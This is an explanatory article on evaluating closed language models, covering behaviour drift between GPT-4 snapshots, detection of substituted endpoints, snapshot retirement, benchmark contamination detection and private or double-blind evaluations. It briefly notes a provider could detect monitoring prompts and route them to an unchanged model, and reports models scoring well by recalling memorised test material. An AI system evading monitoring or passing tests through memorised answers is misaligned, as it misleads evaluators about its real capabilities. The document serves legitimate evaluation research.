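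In a revision that October, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, added 500 composites of their own. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Sampling error can't explain changes of this size, since the margin on each difference is only about ±4 points. GPT-4's results split as follows:

| GPT-4 version | Primes answered correctly | Composites answered correctly |
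|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% |

The June row fits the criticism almost perfectly. The March row fits less well, because the model got some composites right, and a model that always guessed "prime" would have got none. The mismatch probably arises because the two studies tested different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even and so easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

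GPT-4 also changed how it answered. The prompt told it to think step by step, and the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about 4, just enough for a yes or no. When Chen and colleagues removed that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point fall came from the June version no longer writing out its reasoning. A different prompt might have reversed that change in behaviour.

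The study's programming result has a similar weakness. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started adding text around its code, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. Correct code would hardly help a customer whose software pastes the whole answer into a program, because the added text would still break it.

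The study is good evidence that two versions sold under one name can behave very differently. OpenAI had labelled both snapshots with their dates, so the study is not evidence of secret changes.

### Testing which model an endpoint serves

To detect an unannounced change to a model, a tester needs something to compare the endpoint with. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider advertises one model and serves another, such as a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned variant. If the advertised model has open weights, the tester can run them and compare the results with the endpoint's.

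Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models. They sent the same 20 to 25 prompts to an endpoint and to their own copy of the weights, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each. Then they compared the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both had the same character. If the endpoint serves the right model, one answer from each source should match about as well as two answers from the same source. The distance between the sources is:

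average match within the reference + average match within the endpoint − 2 × average match between them

To see whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, a tester can shuffle the labels on the answers many times and count how often the shuffled data give a distance at least as large.

In "Model Equality Testing", Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per test. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's released weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the outputs. Together.ai passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang is one of its founders.

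A failed test shows that the outputs differ, not necessarily that they are worse. On HumanEval, the distance between two endpoints' outputs was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. The test can also miss changes. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, its median detection rate was about 77%.

Outsiders have no weights to use as a reference for a closed model, so the nearest substitute is the developer's own endpoint. Comparing outputs against that endpoint is enough to check a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers, and at one of them the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's own. A reseller could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models from 10 families, includes a method for estimating that share.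 Neither method can show whether the developer's endpoint serves the model the developer described.

Outsiders can compare the developer's endpoint with its own past behavior. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no way to confirm the changes. Two of the companies they asked, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, and two others did not reply. The method also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them.

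The method in a 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes to a model from its text output alone. At temperature zero, most prompts give the same first token every time, but for some prompts two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the first token varies between them. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so if one of the two tokens stops appearing, the model has probably changed. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a larger one.

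These cheap methods don't work well on the newest closed models. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities and has no temperature setting, and when a model reasons privately, testers can't see the first token it generates. Testers can still compare full answers, as Gao and colleagues did, but that method often misses small changes. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to an unchanged copy of the model. When a test detects a change, it can't show whether the provider replaced the model or only some of the hardware it runs on.

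### When a developer retires a snapshot

Even an unchanging snapshot is useful for research only while it is available. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314, the original GPT-4 snapshot, on 26 March 2026 and scheduled gpt-4-0613 to shut down on 23 October. These were the two GPT-4 versions in the drift study. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in the spider-sql run, was also scheduled to shut down on 23 October. Newer models are being retired sooner. The GPT-5 snapshot dated 7 August 2025 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

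OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. Preview versions may get only two weeks. Some developers may be able to arrange continued access through OpenAI's sales team, which could suit a company whose product depends on an old model but is little use to a researcher who wants to check someone else's result years later.

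Once a model snapshot is retired, nobody can rerun a published test on it, even with the original code and questions. Chen and colleagues released their prompts and the models' answers, so readers can still regrade the answers or look for mistakes, but they can't try a new prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor could test their objection only because the March snapshot was still available, and nobody could test it on their 500 composite numbers today. Nobody can rerun a study that used gpt-4-0314 to compare test questions from before and after the end of its training data, either.

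If a closed model produced a correct proof or a working program, anyone can check the proof or run the program, even after the model is retired. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this kind of claim. For claims about a model's general performance, they think closed models are adequate only in principle, because developers would have to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period, and give credible assurances that it had not changed. They knew of no developer that did all of this.

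Downloadable weights solve most of the problem. A researcher can keep a copy, record its version, and run the same test ten years later, whatever the developer does in the meantime. But to be sure of testing the same model, researchers have to run the weights themselves, because a hosting company may not serve what the developer published. The 11 endpoints that failed the model equality test were all serving open-weight models. The largest models also need more computing power than many researchers have. Even with the right weights, different hardware or software can change some answers, so another laboratory should expect a score within the margin of error, but not necessarily an identical one.

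## Finding test questions in training data that outsiders cannot see

A score can be precise and reproducible but may still be too high because the model was trained on the test questions. Repeating the test won't reveal this, since the model has the same advantage every time. Downloading the weights won't reveal it either, because they contain no list of the training texts.

### Contamination and memorisation

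Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. The simplest case is a verbatim copy, for example when a developer collects a web page that hosts the benchmark's files. *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares the forms of contamination to ways a student could learn about an exam in advance. The student might see reworded questions, hear something about the exam (such as that most answers are option C), see the exact questions, or see them with the answers. A translation of the test is another kind of rewording.

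*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes contamination, which is exposure during training, from memorisation, which means that exact or nearly exact copies of training text can be extracted from the trained model. A model may be trained on a question once among a trillion words and retain nothing of it, and a model that has memorised a question might have solved it anyway. Evidence that a model was trained on a test therefore does not by itself show that its score is too high.

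### What OpenAI checked for GPT-4

A developer can search its own training data for test questions. For the exams in the GPT-4 report, OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, then picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data. OpenAI then recalculated each exam score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

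OpenAI acknowledged that its search could miss a match if the two texts differed slightly, and could produce false matches, partly because it ignored the answers. OpenAI did not search the much smaller dataset it used to adjust the model with human feedback, which it thought unlikely to contain any particular question.

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the method brittle because it would miss a copy with different names and numbers. It would never find a translation, but how often it would miss an edited copy depends on where the edits fall. One question in GSM-8K, a set of school math problems, is about James, who writes 3-page letters to 2 friends twice a week. Without spaces and symbols, the question has 80 characters, so it contains 31 different 50-character stretches. If a copy in the training data changed only the name, 26 of the 31 would still match,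 and three stretches picked at random would almost certainly include one of them. If the two numbers changed as well, only 5 would match, and the search would miss the copy nearly 60% of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to compare texts by meaning, though they admitted that there is no objective answer to how similar is too similar.

For most exams, removing the matches barely changed GPT-4's score. The results for individual multiple-choice sections are less tidy:

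| Exam section | Questions | Share matched | Score on matched questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 19% | 73% | 75% |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 100 | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| AP English Literature (high school) | 55 | 82% | 76% | 60% |
| AP World History (high school) | 55 | 27% | 100% | 93% |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate entrance) | 40 | 35% | 71% | 88% |

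OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall, because the differences were generally small and went in both directions. The medical exam, by far the largest, supports this, since its 2-point difference is well within a margin of error of about ±7 points. The small exams are much weaker evidence. Only ten of the AP English Literature questions had no match, so one answer changes the score on those questions by 10 points. The matched questions may also have been harder or easier than the rest, which could explain why GPT-4 scored 20 points lower on the LSAT questions it had apparently seen.

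The 20-point LSAT gap appears as only 10% in the report's column of differences. According to the caption, the column gives the score on unmatched questions minus the score on matched ones, but its figures are changes relative to the overall score.

OpenAI found no matches for the bar exam in GPT-4's training data, but it found matches for a quarter of HumanEval, a set of Python tasks. Excluding the matched tasks lowered GPT-4's HumanEval score from 67% to 65.6%, which implies a score of about 71% on those tasks.

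OpenAI itself disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of the results. The BIG-bench files contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude the files. Roberts and colleagues point out that the string did not keep BIG-bench out of GPT-4's training data.

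In the other case, OpenAI deliberately added practice questions to GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. They came from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and from part of GSM-8K's training set, which is separate from its test set. This is a normal use of practice questions, but it makes GPT-4's 92% on GSM-8K hard to compare with the score of a model that had no such practice. OpenAI advised readers to place the score somewhere between that of a model shown only a few examples and that of a model tuned for the benchmark. About 1% of the GSM-8K test questions matched the training data.

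### Comparing old questions with new ones

Outsiders can't search a model's training data for test questions, but they can compare its scores on questions published before and after that data ends. They need only black-box access, a set of dated questions and the model's cutoff date. When GPT-4 came out, Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, tested it on some of the easiest problems from the competition site Codeforces. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance that its ten successes would all be on the older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

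Narayanan and Kapoor traced the drop in GPT-4's performance on Codeforces problems to a single week. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, which fits its stated cutoff of September 2021. Given only a problem's title, and without internet access, it also produced a link to the right contest, with the round number off by one. OpenAI had used recent problems for the Codeforces rating in its report, and GPT-4 did badly on them, so these findings don't undermine that rating.

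New problems might just be harder than old ones. Roberts and colleagues found a way to test this using 8,116 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If GPT-4 had learned solutions from the web, it should do better on widely copied problems, but only on those from before the cutoff. They fitted a regression of this form:

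pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × (before or after the cutoff)

The pass rate is the share of a problem's test cases that the model's program gets right. The results are odds ratios. For a pass rate p, the odds of passing are p/(1 − p), so a pass rate of 50% means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.045 for GitHub presence means the odds rise by 4.5% with each unit increase in the logarithm of the count.

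For GPT-4, the ratio was 1.045 before the cutoff (95% interval 1.039 to 1.051) and 1.000 after it (0.986 to 1.014). The effect before the cutoff is small, enough to raise a pass rate of 50% to about 51%. Its disappearance after the cutoff matters more, because popularity should have kept predicting success if popular problems were simply easier.

On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, the odds ratio for puzzles published before the cutoff was 1.478, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. GPT-4 solved none of the puzzles published after it, so there is no later ratio for comparison.

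This is good evidence of contamination, but not proof. Roberts and colleagues could not rule out an unknown factor that affected both exposure and performance. They also asked the models to name problems from their numbers. If the models had memorised the most-copied problems, one would expect them to do better on problems with more GitHub presence, but the two were unrelated on both sides of the cutoff. The method cannot show whether a particular question was in the training data. It also doesn't work on most benchmarks, because their creators publish all the questions at once.

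### Asking a model to recite the test

If a model has memorised a test, it may recite parts of it when asked. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for this in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, tests and gold patch, and 15 turns to draw out details it had not supplied. After each turn, another model judged how much new information had appeared. For the worst cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

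All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI published one example from each model but no overall rate, so readers can't tell whether a model could reproduce material from five or 400 of the 500 tasks.

Some examples are stronger evidence than others. Gemini was given only the number of a task from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, and asked for the task's text and solution. It described the fault, named the right file and gave the corrected line, none of which can be worked out from the number.

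GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the exact condition from the gold patch, which also checks for a missing password. The hint did not mention passwords, although a careful programmer might have added that check anyway.

Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the code that every model receives with the task. The example shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it knew the fix.

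None of this shows where the models learned the material. They may have been trained on the projects' public code and release notes but never on the benchmark's files, and either source would raise their scores.

Outsiders could repeat most of this probe, since the benchmark is public and the three models were available through endpoints. They could not have got OpenAI's first piece of evidence the same way, because it came from GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which only OpenAI could read. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, a suspicious success that an outsider could have noticed. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

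The same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and no model produced a complete gold patch from it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for that reason.

Testers with black-box access can also look for recall using TS-Guessing, which hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Many wrong options are possible, so a model that supplies the original one has probably seen the question. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) tests TS-Guessing along with other methods.

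Another sign that a model has seen a question is a lack of variety in its answers. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, sampled 50 answers per question from a version of Llama 2 contaminated with GSM-8K. The answers to leaked questions stayed close to a single wording, while the answers to other questions varied widely. However, a model can also answer an easy question much the same way every time.

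### Checking whether a model prefers the published order

Most evidence that a model is recalling test questions is suggestive, and it is hard to say how often it would mislead. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test, based on the order of the questions, that has a known rate of false alarms. In many benchmarks the order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may have memorised the published order and so assign it a higher probability.

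The simple version compares the log-probability of the whole test in its published order with its log-probability in m random orders:

p = (number of random orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1)

A small p suggests contamination, but with 99 random orders it can never fall below 0.01, and each additional order means running the whole test through the model again. Oren and colleagues therefore divided the questions into 50 blocks. For each block they calculated

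s = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

and then used a standard t-test to check whether the average of s was above zero. This can produce very small p-values from a moderate number of shuffles.

To test the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with ten test sets, each copied between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every test set with at least ten copies, with p-values close to zero, and sometimes detected one with only two. The researchers also applied it to four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

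*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the same test to small open-weight models and got a very different result. With a threshold of 0.001, the test flagged every model except the base version of Gemma. However, its guarantee against false alarms holds only if the published order is arbitrary. One of the flagged benchmarks was XQuAD, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage. If its file keeps those questions together, a model could assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders without having been trained on the file.

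The test requires the log-probability of text that the tester supplies, so it doesn't work on an endpoint that won't return this, such as GPT-6 Astra's. "Black box" in the title means only that the tester doesn't need the weights or training data. The test also fails to detect a benchmark whose questions entered the training data in a different order from the published one.

### Writing a twin of the test

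Testers can measure score inflation without establishing whether a model has seen the test questions, by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM-8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers at the data company Scale AI produced 2,108 problems without help from language models. After three rounds of review and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM-8K, 1,205 problems remained, and these became the new test, GSM1k.

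A twin test is useful only if it is as difficult as the original. Zhang and colleagues gave people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked them to pick out the GSM1k problem. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two older models, trained only on data from before GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both tests.

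Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the original ones, and most versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on them. With about 1,200 questions in each test and scores near 80%, the margin of error on the gap between scores is roughly ±3 points, so chance can't explain the largest drops. The models that assigned the highest probability to the original questions also tended to have the largest gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. The affected models had still learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

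The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. They may still have seen GSM-8K, since GPT-4 had trained on some of its practice questions. Zhang and colleagues suggested that these developers might have had cleaner data, or that their models could solve the problems even without having seen them. They leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

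The scores for closed models date from April to July 2024, and there seem to be no published GSM1k results for the models of 2025 and 2026. The comparison would probably not reveal much now, because top models already scored above 95% on GSM-8K in mid-2024, and a model that gets nearly everything right on both tests cannot show a large gap between them. Checking current models would require a new test matched to a much harder benchmark. Running such a test on a closed model also shows the questions to its developer, so Zhang and colleagues held a few back in case of a leak.

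### What it means to detect nothing

Each detection method checks for a particular trace, so it can miss contamination that leaves a different one. Abbas and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning (further training) four small open-weight models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions, then giving them the original test in English. All four scored higher as the amount of Arabic material increased. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and a small Llama model from 33.2% to 43.1%.

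The researchers then tried to detect the contamination in English. One method, Min-K%++, looks for text whose tokens are unusually easy for the model to predict. On MMLU, it ranked a question the model had seen above one it hadn't only 33% to 44% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Another method, TS-Guessing, gave a clear signal for the Llama model but little consistent signal for the others.

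Fine-tuning on a benchmark exposes a model to the test questions more intensively than a few stray translations in a huge training set would, so real cases of contamination may produce smaller gains. The detectors' failure is still a warning, because they missed contamination that the researchers knew was there.

As a remedy, Abbas and colleagues also proposed asking each question in English, Arabic and French and counting how often the model picks the same answer. For three of the four models, agreement rose after contamination. But agreement also rises when a model knows several languages well, and it changed little for Mistral, which gained the most on MMLU. The researchers call the result a diagnostic rather than proof.

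Even when training data is public, a search can miss contamination. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) searched the training data of Tabula-8B, an open model that makes predictions from tables. For one benchmark task, they found all 753 test rows, with the answers. In another task, the model had to name the day of the week on which someone had exercised. A search found none of the test records, so the task was clean by the usual standard, but 844 records in unrelated tables gave both one of the test dates and its weekday. The model could have answered from memory instead of calculating the weekday. They could not search everything, and they state that their analysis can show contamination but cannot rule it out.

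A simple calculation shows how little a negative result may be worth. Suppose half of all benchmarks have leaked into a model's training data, and a method flags 20% of the leaked ones and 5% of the clean ones. After a negative result, the probability of a leak is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%

which is barely lower than before. A positive result would raise it to 80%. "No contamination detected" is therefore a statement about the method until someone shows how often the method finds contamination that is really there.

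Positive results can mislead too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, cite a 2025 paper in which Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues conclude that language models may complete text verbatim without explicit training on it. The model might have seen near copies, or the text might be easy to predict. Reciting long, arbitrary details is therefore better evidence that a passage was in the training data than reciting a short fix that any programmer might write.

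### How much contamination raises a score

A reader who knows that a model saw a test still can't tell how many points to subtract from its score. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect by training models from scratch on data with a known amount of contamination, from no copies of the test to 3,162. They used the 5,000 test problems of MATH, which require a model to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. The models had between 34 million and 344 million weights.

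Models trained on up to ten copies of the test problems scored about the same as uncontaminated models, which could solve almost none of them. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorised solutions and learned no mathematics that carried over.

Contamination affected the models' probabilities long before it raised their scores. After training on a single copy of the test, almost all the models predicted its text better than the researchers estimated a clean model would, even with unlimited computation. A tester with access to log-probabilities might therefore detect exposure that has not yet affected the score.

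Training on more fresh text also reduced the effect of contamination. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Comparing scores at the two temperatures would be a simple check for memorisation wherever an endpoint lets users set the temperature.

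The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to today's large models. The biggest model in the study trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of them. In a training set of a trillion tokens, the same copies would make up about 0.01%. However, larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their results may change with scale, and that in a frontier model contamination would interact with real reasoning ability, which their models lacked.

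Xu and colleagues continued training existing models on contaminated text. On SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, the score of a model with 500 million weights rose from 29% to 92% after training on the test questions, with or without answers. On GSM-8K, its score rose only from 5% to between 10% and 12%. Part of the SST-2 gain may have come from learning the answer format, because guessing would give about 50%, so a model that scored 29% was probably failing to answer in the required form.

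These experiments show that contamination can account for nearly all of a score or almost none of it. The 8-point drops on GSM1k are better evidence of what happens in practice with well-known models, but they come from one easy benchmark in 2024.

Several researchers have tried to correct a contaminated score instead of discarding it. Xu and colleagues estimate a risk factor from the model's answers to a set of probing questions and reduce the score in proportion:

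adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − risk factor)

For the small model on SST-2, this method lowered the score from 92% to 40%, compared with a clean score of 29%. Other methods suppress memorised answers while the model is writing, which requires control over how it chooses each token. Their developers usually judge them by how close the corrected average is to a clean model's average.

Hou and colleagues show that an accurate average can hide errors on individual questions. If a correction puts the chance of success 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half, the average is exactly right even though the estimate for every question is wrong. They measure the error on each question before averaging, and report that earlier methods do considerably worse by this measure. Checking a correction either way requires a clean version of the same model, and for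 a closed model only the developer could train one.

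## Keeping the questions secret and the results unselected

Contamination is hard to detect and correct for, so many testers try to prevent it by keeping their questions away from developers. This secrecy conflicts with the main advantage of an open suite, which is that anyone can check the answer key. But publishing the questions lets any developer train on them.

Under OpenAI's contribution terms, contributors to OpenAI Evals release their questions and grading rules under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including OpenAI, reuse them for almost any purpose. The software also runs private evals, whose questions stay on the tester's computer until the run begins.

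### What a test reveals to the developer

Running a private test on a closed model reveals the questions to the developer, because the tester has to send their full text to the developer's computers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A student remembers little of the exam afterwards, whereas a developer can log every question and train on it. The tester normally keeps the answer key, but the developer could hire experts to answer the questions.

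Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 255 papers and estimated that researchers had exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks within a year. They counted data that OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on, mainly text that researchers typed into the ChatGPT website. From March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on data sent through its API unless the customer agreed. The estimate doesn't show that OpenAI trained on any of the samples.

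Some developers agree not to keep an evaluator's prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that these no-logging arrangements and contracts have long kept outside test prompts confidential. But the evaluator has to trust the developer to follow them, and the questions could still leak into a later training run by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more broadly that people find it hard to trust an evaluation, or the evaluator's independence, when the evaluator has no privacy from the model's owner.

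### Marking, locking and replacing the questions

The simplest precaution is to mark each file with a canary string, as BIG-bench does. This works only if everyone who copies the questions also copies the string and developers search their training data for it. The precaution did not keep all of BIG-bench out of GPT-4's training data. The string can also provide evidence of contamination afterwards, because a model that reproduces it must have been trained on text containing it, though that text could be a web page about canary strings rather than the test itself.

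Encryption keeps the questions from programs that collect web pages for training. The creators can post the questions in an encrypted file with the password beside it, because these programs normally won't open the file. But a person can open it in seconds, and a single user who reposts the questions unencrypted undoes the protection. Encryption also doesn't hide the questions from whoever operates a model's endpoint, because the tester has to decrypt them before sending them.

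Another approach is to keep adding new questions. LiveCodeBench, launched in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. The tester has to rely on the developer's stated cutoff date. There may also be few problems published after that date, and a score of 70% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about ±13 points. Models with different cutoffs are tested on different problems, so one model may do better because its problems were easier.

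On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, members of the public write the prompts. Each visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A model can't memorise a prompt before a visitor writes it, but its developer receives every prompt the model answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

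Such data can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, though it gained little on other tasks. Arena objects that the result doesn't carry over to a site where people vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as judge. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but new prompts often resemble old ones, and a developer with millions of old prompts can prepare for them.

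### Private questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal draws partly on economic theory, in which a developer that doesn't know how an evaluator will weight several measures has to spread its effort across all of them.

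One of their models for this is NIST's face-recognition testing. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test is over. The images never have to leave NIST. The developers of leading language models don't hand over their weights, so an evaluator who copies NIST's secrecy still has to send the questions to an endpoint.

Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL. It tries to limit the effect of leaked questions by excluding models that may already have received them through an API. Scale AI also sells training data to model developers, and Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, see a conflict of interest when a company tests its own clients' models. They add that a company's annotators may prefer answers from models trained on that company's data, which would bias the results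 unintentionally.

Truong and colleagues don't fully address one drawback of the proposal. Their definition of content includes the answer key and the grading rule, the parts of OpenAI's public registry where outsiders found mistakes. If a benchmark's owner keeps these parts private, readers have to trust the owner to find the errors.

### Who owned FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had trouble with both ownership and errors. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished, so many people assumed that no AI company could see them. The next month, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had achieved a record score on the benchmark, and Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported it.

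In January 2025, after contributors and others had complained, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. For those, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

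Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know that OpenAI was funding the project and had access to the data. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the contract had barred the group from revealing either fact. Epoch AI later said it could at least have told contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. According to The Decoder, most contributors believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

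OpenAI denied that it had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3, and Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that it would not train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. Access to the problems can also help a developer that doesn't train on them, for instance in choosing between versions of a model. The holdout set would guard against copied solutions, but a developer could still work out its own. A model that does much worse on the holdout problems than on the rest would still arouse suspicion, provided the two sets are equally hard.

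In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Publishing the problems would have let many more mathematicians look for those errors sooner. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the set now has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest.

### The double-blind pilot

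All these arrangements depend on a promise by somebody who can see the questions. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which it would not see the questions and the evaluators would not see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The questions and the weights both went into a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt the data they are processing so that even the people running the machine can't read it.

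Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. The developer or the evaluator rents the machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the memory with it. Whoever rented the machine can switch it off but has no other special power.
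3. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Both sides compare it with the hash of the software they agreed to run.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and any code for the test. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, as long as the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
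5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should get them. When it shuts down, it destroys the temporary key.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small member of the Gemini family, running on one NVIDIA H100 processor in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute for auditing AI, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. They came from a reserve that no model had processed before, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model, using its own prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

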